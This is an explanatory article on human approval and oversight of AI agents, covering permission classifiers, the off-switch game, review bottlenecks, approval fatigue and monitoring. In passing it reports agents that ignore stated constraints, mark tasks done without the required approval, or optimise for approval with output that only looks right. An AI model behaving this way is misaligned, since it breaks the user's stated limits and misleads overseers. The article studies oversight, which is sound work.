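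Without diffs showing how files had changed, harm on the dangerous tasks rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. In one task, the user asked for a deployment with a compiled tool, and the tool also overwrote a source file. A list of changed files would have shown only that the file had been modified, but the diff showed that a comment had replaced the program.

Caper's approver is a model, and Wu and colleagues tested no human reviewers, so the benefit of these reports to people is unknown. When they used a weaker model as the approver, the reports cut its false rejection rate from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm on the dangerous tasks rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The weaker model approved more often without getting better at recognising danger. A hurried user, especially one who already approves from habit, might react to a tidy report in the same way.

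Caper also observes only one run, and only of shell commands. Its report on the second version of the downloads script would have listed the attempt to send an email but, like any trial on an ordinary evening, would not have warned the user about the holiday. A program that needs the network may also fail in the isolated run, and the user then gets a report of that failure.

### Languages with fewer possibilities

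Developers can restrict the agent to a language with a small vocabulary chosen for one kind of behaviour, rather than letting it write any program. This leaves the user less to learn and lets the harness check the result more thoroughly, but the agent can produce only behaviours that the vocabulary covers.

A script in the robot language Playful is a set of statements about what the robot should do under which conditions. A robot might search for a ball, look at the ball once it has seen it, and grasp the ball when it is close. The robot checks all the statements continuously, so their order doesn't matter. In *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models*, Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf (2026) had Claude Code write scripts that make the humanoid robot Pepper greet visitors or guard a place. The scripts call small Python programs that handle the sensors and motors.

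The agent's first scripts worked but were a poor guide to the robot's behaviour, because much of the decision-making was in the Python programs. Berenz and colleagues counted 40 logical elements, such as conditions and priorities, in the scripts and 41 in the Python code. An expert then wrote guidelines that required the agent to keep safety constraints visible and describe the behaviour fully in the script, so that nobody had to read the Python. With these guidelines, the scripts contained 76 logical elements and the Python code 19. This is an improvement, but 11 conditions that affect the behaviour were still in the Python, and the scripts had nearly twice as many elements to read. Berenz and colleagues have not yet tested whether users can predict the robot's behaviour from a script.

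Games can use stricter languages, since a failed request does little harm. *Real-Time World Crafting* (Drake and Dong, 2025) presents a game in which players invent spells by describing them. A player might ask for a controllable wind pixie that teleports them when they call. The model turns this request into a list of ready-made components: a projectile, the element wind, player control and a button that triggers the teleport. The game checks the list, fills in missing values with defaults, and replaces an unusable spell with a harmless fizzle.

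The drawback is that a spell can only combine components the developers have already built. In another part of the game, the model writes lower-level rules for how new materials interact with their neighbours. These rules produced large patterns that the developers had not planned, but such patterns are hard to foresee by reading the rules. In a pilot with six players, some had trouble telling what the system could do. The players did not know the underlying language, so the pilot can't show whether reading it would have helped them.

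Hsu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IF:CARGO*, tested a puzzle game in which players control robots by writing if-then rules in ordinary language. A model translates each rule into a fixed format with a condition, an action and a target, which the game follows exactly. The 24 players rated how predictable and controllable the robots were on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.50 on the first level, but 3.50 on a level with repeating commands, 3.42 on the harder of two levels with several robots, and about 3.6 on the final level, where rules could conflict and the player had to set priorities. The cause of the lower ratings is unclear, because the puzzles also became harder and the study didn't compare this way of writing rules with another. The ratings are consistent with a familiar difficulty in programming, that a person can understand each rule and still not foresee what several rules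 will do together.

Hsu and colleagues propose showing players the translated rule, what triggers it, and which rule has priority. Players could then compare what they wrote with the translated rule before the robot moves. The researchers also asked the players what would change if the game stopped accepting free text. A third expected less freedom, and about a fifth expected to have less to think about.

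## What approval adds to predictability and fit with intentions

An approval step can improve a behaviour by stopping a flaw before later steps build on it, or by revealing a wish that the original request left out. For example, a user reviewing a script that deletes old downloads might notice that it checks the wrong date. They might also see a signed lease among the deleted files and realise that PDFs should stay. Catching the flaw and discovering the wish depend on different abilities. A programmer can check every line of the script without learning that its owner cares about PDFs, and an owner who can't read code can still recognise a file they wanted to keep.

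### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent needs 20 steps for a task, and each step has a 5% chance of containing a flaw. If the flaws are independent, so that a flaw in one step doesn't change the chance of a flaw in another, all the steps are sound in 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of runs. Now suppose a user reviews every step and catches a share *d* of the flaws, which the agent then corrects. The share of clean runs becomes

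(1 − 0.05 × (1 − *d*))²⁰.

A user who catches 80% of the flaws raises the share of clean runs to 82%, compared with only 41% for a user who catches 13.6%. (The section on approval from habit explains the 13.6% figure.) The formula assumes that every correction works. If each corrected step had the same 5% chance of a new flaw and the user reviewed it again, the 82% would fall only to 81%.

The assumption of independence matters more. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, treats it as a useful starting point that the evidence does not confirm. One study it covers found that coding agents' failures cluster at a particular stage of the work. In another, agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went off course and rarely recovered.

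Earlier mistakes can also cause later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning. The researchers reviewed failed runs by hand and estimated that something similar had happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general-purpose assistants), 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household tasks. They warn that judging which steps are correct in such tasks is partly subjective.

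A similar pattern appears between sessions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents. After a session with at least one visible breakdown between developer and agent, the chance of a breakdown in the next session on the same project was 51.9%, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. Part of this difference may come from projects that are difficult throughout, or from developers who complain more readily.

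The share of clean runs depends on whether flaws cluster. Suppose flaws come in groups of five and each step has a 1% chance of starting a group. The average is still about one flaw per run, but 82% of runs are now clean without any reviewer. A high share of clean runs is therefore not evidence that review works unless it is compared with the share without review. The other 18% of runs contain several flaws each, and early review helps more in these runs than the simple formula suggests, because a user who stops the first flaw in a group prevents the other four instead of having to untangle all five in the finished result.

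### What one approval step is worth

Catching flaws is only part of the calculation, since a reviewer also takes time and sometimes rejects good work. Let *p* be the chance that a proposal is flawed, *L* the harm a flawed proposal does if it runs, and *V* the value of a sound one. Let *d* be the reviewer's catch rate, *f* the false rejection rate and *c* the cost of the review. If the agent acts without asking, the expected value is

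(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*.

With an approval step, only the proposals that the reviewer lets through have any effect, and the expected value is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*V* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L* − *c*.

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the value of the approval step:

*p·L·d* − (1 − *p*)*·V·f* − *c*.

The three terms are the harm avoided, the good work lost and the cost of the review.

Suppose that one proposal in ten is flawed, that a flawed proposal does 60 units of harm, and that a sound one does 10 units of good. An agent that acts without asking then does an average of 3 units of net good per proposal. A perfect reviewer adds 6 units, before subtracting the time the review takes. A reviewer who never rejects sound work but catches only 13.6% of the flaws adds about 0.8. If each review takes user time worth 1 unit, approval by this second reviewer is slightly worse than no review.

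False rejections can cancel the benefit too. In this example, a reviewer who has a catch rate of 13.6% and rejects about 9% of sound proposals adds nothing, even if the review is free. The permission classifier in Wu and colleagues' Caper has a catch rate of 84.3% and a false rejection rate of 1.0%, so it would add about 5. Without the report of effects, its false rejection rate was 61.8%, and at that rate it would add only 0.4 even if it stopped every dangerous command.

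The formula treats a rejection as final. If the user instead refines the proposal and gets a version that works, a false rejection causes only some delay, and catching a flaw gains the value of the working version as well as avoiding the harm. A perfect reviewer would then add 7 instead of 6. Rollback makes approval less valuable because it reduces the harm that approval could prevent. If the harness can restore the folder completely, reducing the harm from a flaw to 5, even a perfect reviewer who rejects flawed proposals outright adds just 0.5.

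When letting the agent act without approval would lose on average, approval should be compared with forbidding the action. Suppose the harm is 120 instead of 60. Acting without asking now loses 3 on average, so forbidding the action would be better. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the flaws reduces the loss to about 1.4, which is still worse than doing nothing. An approval prompt can therefore do harm if it leads people to permit an action they would otherwise have forbidden.

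### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a well-known model from AI safety research of when a machine itself has reason to wait for a human decision. In the model, a robot works for a human's benefit but is unsure what a particular action would be worth to her. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action has a value *U*, and switching off has a value of zero.

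The human in the basic version knows *U* and lets the robot act exactly when *U* is not negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is then never worse than the better of the robot's other two options. It is strictly better if the robot thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative. The gain from waiting is

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] · Pr(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · Pr(*U* < 0) }.

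In the example above, *U* is 10 with probability 0.9 and −60 with probability 0.1. The two terms are 9 and 6, so the gain is 6, the same as for the perfect reviewer. If the harm is 120, the terms are 9 and 12 and the gain is 9, because the robot's best alternative is now to switch itself off and give up the good outcomes. The gain can't be negative because the robot loses nothing by asking, and the human's answer gives it information about whether the action is good. Such information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who uses it well.

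The result depends on a human who is never wrong and whose answers cost nothing. To allow for mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who lets the robot act with probability

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)).

When β is close to zero, she is almost always right. As β grows, her answers become more like coin tosses, and she makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

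Δ = σ² · E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| · Pr(*C*).

Here π′ is the rate at which she becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting helps when the robot is uncertain and her answers closely follow the value of the action. It can do harm when the robot already has good reason to be confident and she often overrules it by mistake. The example given is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also notes that a robot that is too uncertain about what the human wants will have a strong incentive to wait but will be too inefficient to be useful.

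A user who approves from habit makes a different kind of mistake from the human in this model. The modelled human stops a harmful action at least half the time, however large β becomes, so a catch rate of 13.6% is outside the model's range. A habitual approver tends to say yes, and the approval step helps only if they are more likely to stop bad proposals than good ones. If they stop 13.6% of proposals regardless of quality, the original example gives 0.136 × (6 − 9), a loss of about 0.4 before counting the effort of review. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude more generally that the robot never does better by waiting if the human's choice is unrelated to the value of the action.

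Even a human who reasons perfectly may lack information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the example of an assistant that has obtained code to delete some of the user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

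| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average payoff rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, because a mistake with the old code does little damage and the user can infer from a question that the code is new.

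Approval works better when the assistant can tell the user what it knows. A user who knows both the system version and the code type can approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, which gives an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, an assistant that can communicate everything it has observed can leave every decision to the human without loss. Partial improvements are less reliable, and they also construct cases in which giving the human somewhat more information makes the assistant's best policy defer less often.

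Current coding agents do not carry out such calculations, and the harness makes them wait whether or not waiting is worthwhile. The game is more useful to the person who sets the permissions, because it gives them a reason to require approval where the user has information the agent lacks, and to include the agent's information in the approval prompt.

### How often agents misread what users want

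In the off-switch game, the human already knows what the action is worth to her. Real users often work this out only after seeing a proposal, and it is hard to measure how often their agents have misunderstood them.

He, Liang and Liang (2026), in *AppLooper*, describe a development system in which an application's owner inspects each version and has the final say on its release. They support it partly with a finding that 91.49% of visible misalignments that were eventually resolved required explicit correction by the user. The figure comes from Tang and colleagues, who used a language model to search session logs for breakdowns and counted only those to which the developer had objected. They found 16,118, but the logs showed a resolution for only 1,504 (9.33%). Of those 1,504, the agent fixed 91.49% after the developer objected, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself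 in 2.99%.

The data include only breakdowns that provoked an objection, so unsurprisingly most of the recorded fixes followed one. Mistakes that an agent noticed and repaired before anyone complained are missing. The figure therefore does not mean that users have to correct nine-tenths of what agents do, or nine-tenths of their mistakes.

Agents misread the developer's intent in 26.95% of breakdowns, and in 44.10% of those the request had left out something important, so misreadings of incomplete requests make up about 12% of all breakdowns. For example, one developer asked for pagination and wanted page-by-page navigation, but the agent built a page that kept loading more items as the user scrolled. More often, in 38.33% of breakdowns, agents violated a constraint that the developer had stated explicitly. These developers needed a way to enforce what they wanted, not an approval step to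 discover it. Some agents marked tasks as done without the approval that the developer had told them to wait for, which is a good reason to have the harness enforce approval.

Estimates of how often users object depend heavily on the counting method. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 breakdowns per user message in code editors and 0.051 in command-line tools. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) report that users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. Tang and colleagues included an earlier release of the SWE-chat data, but they grouped related messages into one episode and discarded nearly half of the candidate episodes for lack of evidence, whereas Baumann and colleagues classified every message separately. Both studies rely on developers who share their logs publicly, and neither count includes developers who repair the code without saying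 anything.

Baumann and colleagues also traced what happened to the code, using records that include developers' own edits. Only 59.4% of what the agents wrote survived into the developers' commits, the saved changes in version control, and developers chose to leave out most of the rest. Agents rarely asked for clarification, so users often had to find mismatches with their intentions after the agent had done the work. In sessions where agents wrote nearly all of the committed code, 65.0% of their output survived. This could mean the code was better or the users looked less closely.

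Some wishes recur so often that users write them down in advance. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (Dong, Sampath and colleagues, 2025) examined 91 files of standing instructions that engineers at a large technology company had written for a coding agent. The engineers wanted the agent to follow the local code style, reuse existing functions and avoid unrelated changes, and some told it to present a plan for approval or to ask when unsure. An approval step can help a user discover such a rule, but rediscovering it at every prompt wastes effort.

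### Agreeing on a plan before the work begins

A plan gives the user something to react to before the agent has spent much time on the task. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype built around this idea. The agent browses the web, writes and runs code, and handles files. If a request is unclear, it first asks a question. It then lists the steps of its plan in ordinary language, and the user can change them directly or by sending a message. The agent begins only after the user accepts the plan.

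During the run, the user can pause the agent or take control of its browser. The agent can also ask for help, although it is instructed to try its other options first. To identify risky actions, the harness uses labels that developers assigned in advance. Scrolling is never irreversible, so it needs no approval, while uploading a file always needs it. Clicking a button may be harmless or may place an order, so a second model judges whether the click needs the user's approval.

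Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 GAIA questions, with a language model simulating the user. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer models have long outperformed.

| Who helped the agent | Questions answered correctly | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30.3% | None |
| A simulated user running on a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| A simulated user on the same model, with extra information about each question | 51.9% | 10% |

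The extra information, which included a plan a person had written for answering the question, helped more than using a stronger model did. This fits the argument that approval is most useful when the user knows something the agent doesn't.

However, this is weak evidence for approval itself. The simulated user could comment on the plan, help when the agent was stuck, and provide an answer if the agent had none. The better-informed user provided the final answer in 18% of the tasks, and the experiment did not separate this help from the effect of reviewing the plan. GAIA questions also have fixed correct answers, so there were no personal wishes for the simulated user to discover.

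A smaller study with 12 people addressed that question more directly. They used the system to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and work out whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes. Many edited the plan before accepting it, usually to add their own preferences. Others noticed a problem only while the agent was working, for example when it assumed that the user did not live in Washington State and looked up the wrong aquarium prices. Participants pointed out that neither they nor the agent could foresee every criterion when planning. Some also wanted approval prompts to offer an option to refine, in addition to yes and no.

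Participants' changes during the run had mixed success. One participant complained that the agent seemed set on its original idea and did not adapt when they added an option. Others let doubtful results pass. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and trusted the answer anyway. The study shows that people use a plan to express preferences, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show how much better the results were.

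### Feeling in control and predicting what happens

An earlier experiment, reported in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024), did compare different ways of involving the user. The researchers first watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT and found that they often had to correct the model's unstated assumptions. They then built two tools that displayed such assumptions and let users edit them before the model wrote the code. One tool split the task into small steps, each with its own assumptions and code. The other covered the whole task in three phases: assumptions, a plan and then the code. A third tool, the baseline, solved the whole task in one go and accepted corrections only through further messages.

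Eighteen experienced Python users completed two tasks with each tool, 108 attempts in all. Kazemitabaar and colleagues had chosen and altered the tasks so that the model failed every time without help. In one task, the user wanted Nivea's highest-rated products, but the data listed several Nivea sub-brands under separate names and the ratings needed cleaning. When participants thought they had finished, the experimenter checked the result and gave a hint if a fault remained.

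Participants felt significantly more in control with the stepwise and phased tools than with the baseline. They also found it easier to check the results and to intervene when something went wrong. One participant said they tended to "just go with it" when assumptions were fixed, but were more critical when they could edit them. But completion times did not differ significantly, and failures were too rare to compare, partly because participants received hints.

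A better measure of how well participants checked is how often faults remained when they thought they were done. This happened 31 times: 13 with the baseline, 10 with the phased tool and 8 with the stepwise tool. The difference was in the expected direction but not statistically significant (*p* = .606), and with only 18 participants, the experiment could have missed a real improvement. Experienced users overlooked faults with all three tools, even though the researchers had told them they were responsible for finding mistakes. One participant felt less need to check the stepwise tool's result because they had already inspected each step. That is reasonable if the inspections were thorough, but it could also leave a mistake in place.

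Kazemitabaar and colleagues note that they measured perceived control and that future work should measure actual control. The same caution applies to Magentic-UI, which participants rated as easy to use, and to the robots in Hsu and colleagues' puzzle game, whose predictability players rated. Such ratings show how confident people felt, not whether they could predict what a behaviour would do. Fakhoury and colleagues' study of TiCoder came closer to measuring that ability because it tested whether programmers judged code correctly, but a person can recognise a wrong program without being able to predict how a correct one will handle an unusual case.

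Enforced approval guarantees that an action waits for the user's consent. Predicting what happens after the user says yes is harder. Researchers could test how well people do this by asking them what a behaviour they have been shown will do in several new situations, then running it and comparing the results with their answers. For the downloads script, the situations might include an old PDF, an old spreadsheet and the first night after five weeks away.

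## What approval costs in time and attention

The formula for the value of an approval step uses a single number, *c*, for the time and attention a review takes, but that number combines several things. Suppose the prompt for the downloads script appears while the user is writing an email. The agent waits until the user notices, and the user then has to leave the email, remember what the script is for and understand the proposal. If something is wrong, they also have to write a correction, wait for the new version and check it.

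In an example with invented numbers, switching to a proposal takes 1 minute and understanding it takes 4, so a proposal that the user accepts immediately takes 5 minutes. A correction takes 2 minutes to write, and returning to check the new version takes another 5. If the user sends back three proposals in ten and every revision is sound, the user spends an average of 5 + 0.3 × 7, or 7.1 minutes, on each proposal. The first review takes 5 of those minutes, even when nothing is wrong.

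### Waiting, switching and reading

Most waits for an agent are short. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. By early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes.

Many developers start more agents while they wait. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people who regularly did this, most often with three sessions at once, and found that they usually started another session because they were idle. One, who ran five or six sessions, was "always answering questions from the machine". As they switched between sessions, participants missed requests for input, forgot which session was doing what, and struggled to resume a task after an interruption.

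Long and colleagues then built a tool with a shared plan, a log of each session and a dashboard showing which agents needed attention. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate, supervised one more agent at peak and reported less switching. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. A dashboard helps people find a waiting agent, but they still have to understand what that agent proposes.

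People read more slowly than agents write. Long and colleagues cite estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. They also cite a figure of about 3,200 words of output for a single task in Anthropic's data. At an average adult reading speed of 238 words a minute, reading that would take more than 13 minutes.

Users may also keep checking code after they approve it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) studied programmers using GitHub Copilot, which then completed code as they typed. They took an average of 6.1 seconds to accept or reject a suggestion, but checking time averaged 15.2 seconds when it included checks made after acceptance. These figures don't help much in estimating how long it takes to review an agent's proposal today, because the proposal may change many files.

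*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Most reported a lighter workload, but many found supervising the agents mentally demanding.

### More proposals than one person can review

Suppose a user's agents produce 12 changes an hour and each takes 10 minutes to review. One person working without a break clears 6 an hour, so the queue grows by 6 an hour. After an eight-hour day, 48 changes are waiting, which is another full day of reviewing. In general, if λ changes arrive each hour and a review takes *t* minutes, *n* reviewers can clear 60*n*/*t* an hour, and the queue grows by

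λ − 60*n*/*t*

changes an hour whenever that number is positive.

Corrections reduce the capacity further. If a quarter of all reviews lead to a new version that needs its own review, each change needs 1/(1 − 0.25), or 1.33, reviews on average. The same person then finishes only 4.5 changes an hour.

Delays also appear before the reviewer reaches full capacity. In the simplest queueing model, where changes arrive at random and some reviews take longer than others, the average time from proposal to decision is 1/(μ − λ) hours, where μ is the number of changes a person can review in an hour and λ is the average number that arrive in an hour. If a reviewer can handle 6 changes an hour, the average time is 20 minutes when 3 arrive an hour and one hour when 5 arrive.

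A team that does not want to slow its agents can add reviewers, spend less time on each change, or let changes through without human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company that seems to have done all three. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before the author merges it. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

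| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times as many) |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. These figures imply, roughly, that the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew by about two-thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers, while the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

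Someone who approves without comment may have read carefully and found nothing to criticise, and He and colleagues could not observe how closely anyone read. Still, if each person has a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, one would expect this pattern.

AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They did not go through more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. At He and colleagues' company, overall delays eventually fell because more changes bypassed detailed human review. Among pull requests with written comments, the slowest tenth still took about 73 hours or more in 2026, up from 63 hours before the increase.

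Code quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones stayed flat, and developers did not spend disproportionate effort fixing bugs after merging AI-written code. Perhaps the missing reviews would have caught little, or perhaps the damage takes longer to appear, since these measures miss many defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case because it had unlimited budgets for AI tools. AI adoption was not random, and He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI use multiplies a developer's output by 1.46, well below the raw figure of 2.09.

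Evidence from other organisations is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations involved in AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused much of it. Among "fleet operators", whose work showed more signs of automation, the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before these tools were in use.

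Automated reviewers can shorten human review. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers handed review to agents more than any other supervisory task, and one said that obvious mistakes were gone by the time they looked. But people need to check the automated comments too. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of respondents checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid. The study found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the problem of volume.

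### From approving actions to watching the agent

Users can also save time by no longer deciding on every action in advance. Anthropic's study of Claude Code found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

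The rise in interruptions alongside automatic approval suggests that users are supervising the agent differently. A user who approves every action can correct the agent at the prompt and rarely needs to stop it, while one who lets it run has to interrupt to make the same correction. Anthropic therefore describes a move from approving actions in advance to monitoring the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. Inattention could also explain the increase in automatic approval, especially since Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that repeated prompts make people stop paying attention.

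The figures are consistent with this account but do not establish it. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so new users' low rate of automatic approval partly reflects a setting they had not changed. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more guidance. The news site The Decoder interprets the same data to mean that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new users. Experienced users still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the study can't show whether they were watching during those turns.

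In a sample of 500,000 interruptions classified by Claude, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases and found the agent slow, stuck or excessive in 17%. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they stop the agent to inform or correct it in only about 3% of turns. Another reason for caution is that, in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave their agents more autonomy also more often approved actions without close review.

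Monitoring is most practical when a task has too many steps to approve one by one. On Anthropic's public service for developers, Claude's classifications suggest that a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Monitoring also requires enough time to stop the agent before it does harm, or a way to reverse the harm afterwards. Neither is possible with an email like the one the downloads script sent. Claude classified only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls as irreversible, so such cases appear rare, though a single one can still do serious harm.

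### Training agents to need fewer corrections

Developers can save users time by training the agent to reach an acceptable result in fewer rounds of feedback. Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) did this for robots in *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*. Thirty-five people without expertise in robot code taught simulated robots 78 tasks by chat. After each message, a language model wrote code and the user watched the robot. The user could give up to seven rounds of feedback and then recorded whether the task had succeeded.

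The researchers trained the model on 299 successful conversations and kept 27 of the tasks for testing. In the main version, the model learned to predict the rest of a conversation, including the user's future comments. After each user message, it generated eight possible continuations, chose the one that succeeded in the fewest turns, and ran only the first piece of code from it. A second version learned to skip the conversation and write the final code directly.

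| Model, on the test tasks | Sessions that succeeded | With the first code | After corrections | Average turns in successful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.4% | 17.5% | 21.9% | 2.4 |
| Trained to write the final code directly | 59.4% | 41.7% | 17.8% | 1.6 |
| Trained to predict the conversation | 66.3% | 34.8% | 31.5% | 1.9 |

Comparing the two trained models by turns alone would favour the less successful one. It needed the fewest turns of any version but succeeded less because it made worse use of corrections when its first attempt failed.

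Training shortened successful sessions by half a turn, which saves about half a minute, since the median turn took 56 seconds, mostly spent watching the robot. It saved more time by preventing failed sessions, which ran for five to six turns with the original model. If failed sessions stayed that long after training, the average over all sessions would fall from about 4.3 turns to 3.1. On physical robots, success across eight tasks rose from 53.8% to 75%, while successful sessions averaged 2.9 turns with both models.

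Users did not know which model they were teaching, so they could not deliberately favour the trained one. But they alone judged success, and a system that searches for the shortest route to a user's approval gains as much from a movement that only looks right as from a correct one.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, take a different approach and train an assistant to stop where the user has a real choice to make. They tested it on suggestions that appear while a person types, a simpler setting than an agent that runs its own code. For training, they cut an existing program at a random point and had a second model estimate how predictable the following text was. The assistant learned to suggest the longest continuation of *i* tokens (words or pieces of words) for which

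−log₂ *P*(next *i* tokens | program so far) < η.

In the user study, η was 4, so the method included text only while the probability of the whole continuation remained above 1 in 16. This rule is based on empowerment, which here measures how much one can learn about the program's future from a person's next action. Empowerment can't exceed the unpredictability of that action, so the person loses little influence when the assistant writes a line that everyone would have written.

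However, the predictability of a line of code is an imperfect guide to how much harm it could do to a particular user. Scripts that clear out old files usually delete them, so the assistant might confidently write a line that deletes the user's lease.

Eighteen programmers spent 15 minutes with this assistant and 15 with an untrained one, without knowing which was which. The researchers had capped the untrained assistant's suggestions at 20 tokens. The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333, and its suggestions averaged 44 characters, compared with 82, so participants had about two-thirds less text to read. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18%, and later deleted fewer characters from each accepted suggestion. Of the participants, 78% preferred the trained assistant.

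Because there were fewer suggestions overall, the number that each person accepted fell from about 21 to 17. The main benefit was therefore less unwanted text, although participants still turned down more than nine suggestions in ten. Ellis and colleagues warn that a high acceptance rate can mislead, because a suggestion may look good and introduce a bug. They propose a score that is zero for an incorrect program and otherwise

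0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written).

A correct program that required reading 1,000 tokens and writing 200 would score about 0.82, but only 0.55 if the reading rose to 5,000 tokens. The trained assistant scored best in tests in which a language model played the programmer. The human results cover preferences, acceptance and deletions, so they can't show whether people ended up with more correct programs.

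### When fewer corrections mean less scrutiny

A fall in corrections can mean that the agent has improved or that the user has stopped noticing its mistakes. Suppose 100 proposals contain 20 mistakes, and the user corrects 10 and misses 10. If the agent improves and makes only 10 mistakes, a user who still catches half will correct 5 and miss 5. If the agent stays the same but the user tires and catches only a quarter, they will also correct 5 but miss 15.

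In Anthropic's internal data from August to December 2025, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes better work a plausible explanation for the drop, so these data are more informative than a count of corrections alone. But Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and a session with a flaw that both Claude and the user missed could still count as a success.

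A low number of corrections means very little when few people review the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects were closed without explicit review. Among these AI-assisted pull requests, contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, while the reverse was true for pull requests written by humans alone.

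Someone has to check a sample of the accepted proposals, without relying on the user's judgement, to tell whether the agent's work has improved or the user's scrutiny has weakened. A second reviewer could examine the sample carefully or run tests that neither the agent nor the user has seen. In the example, a thorough check of all the accepted proposals would find 5 flaws if the agent had improved and 15 if the user had become less attentive.

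## Approval from habit

Approval fatigue is the decline in a user's attention as permission requests repeat. Suppose a coding agent asks for permission 50 times in an afternoon, and every request is harmless. A user who spends a few seconds reading each one finds no problems, and would have got the same result sooner by clicking "yes" without reading. By the fiftieth request, that user may be approving requests unread.

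Some of the decline is reasonable. A user who starts out considering every rate of dangerous requests equally likely should, after *n* harmless requests in a row, put the probability that the next one is dangerous at 1/(*n* + 2). That is 1 in 12 after ten requests and 1 in 52 after fifty, so reading carefully becomes less useful each time. But this estimate describes the average request. A request to delete a folder is riskier than a request to read a file, and a user who has stopped looking at the prompts after 50 file reads won't notice the difference.

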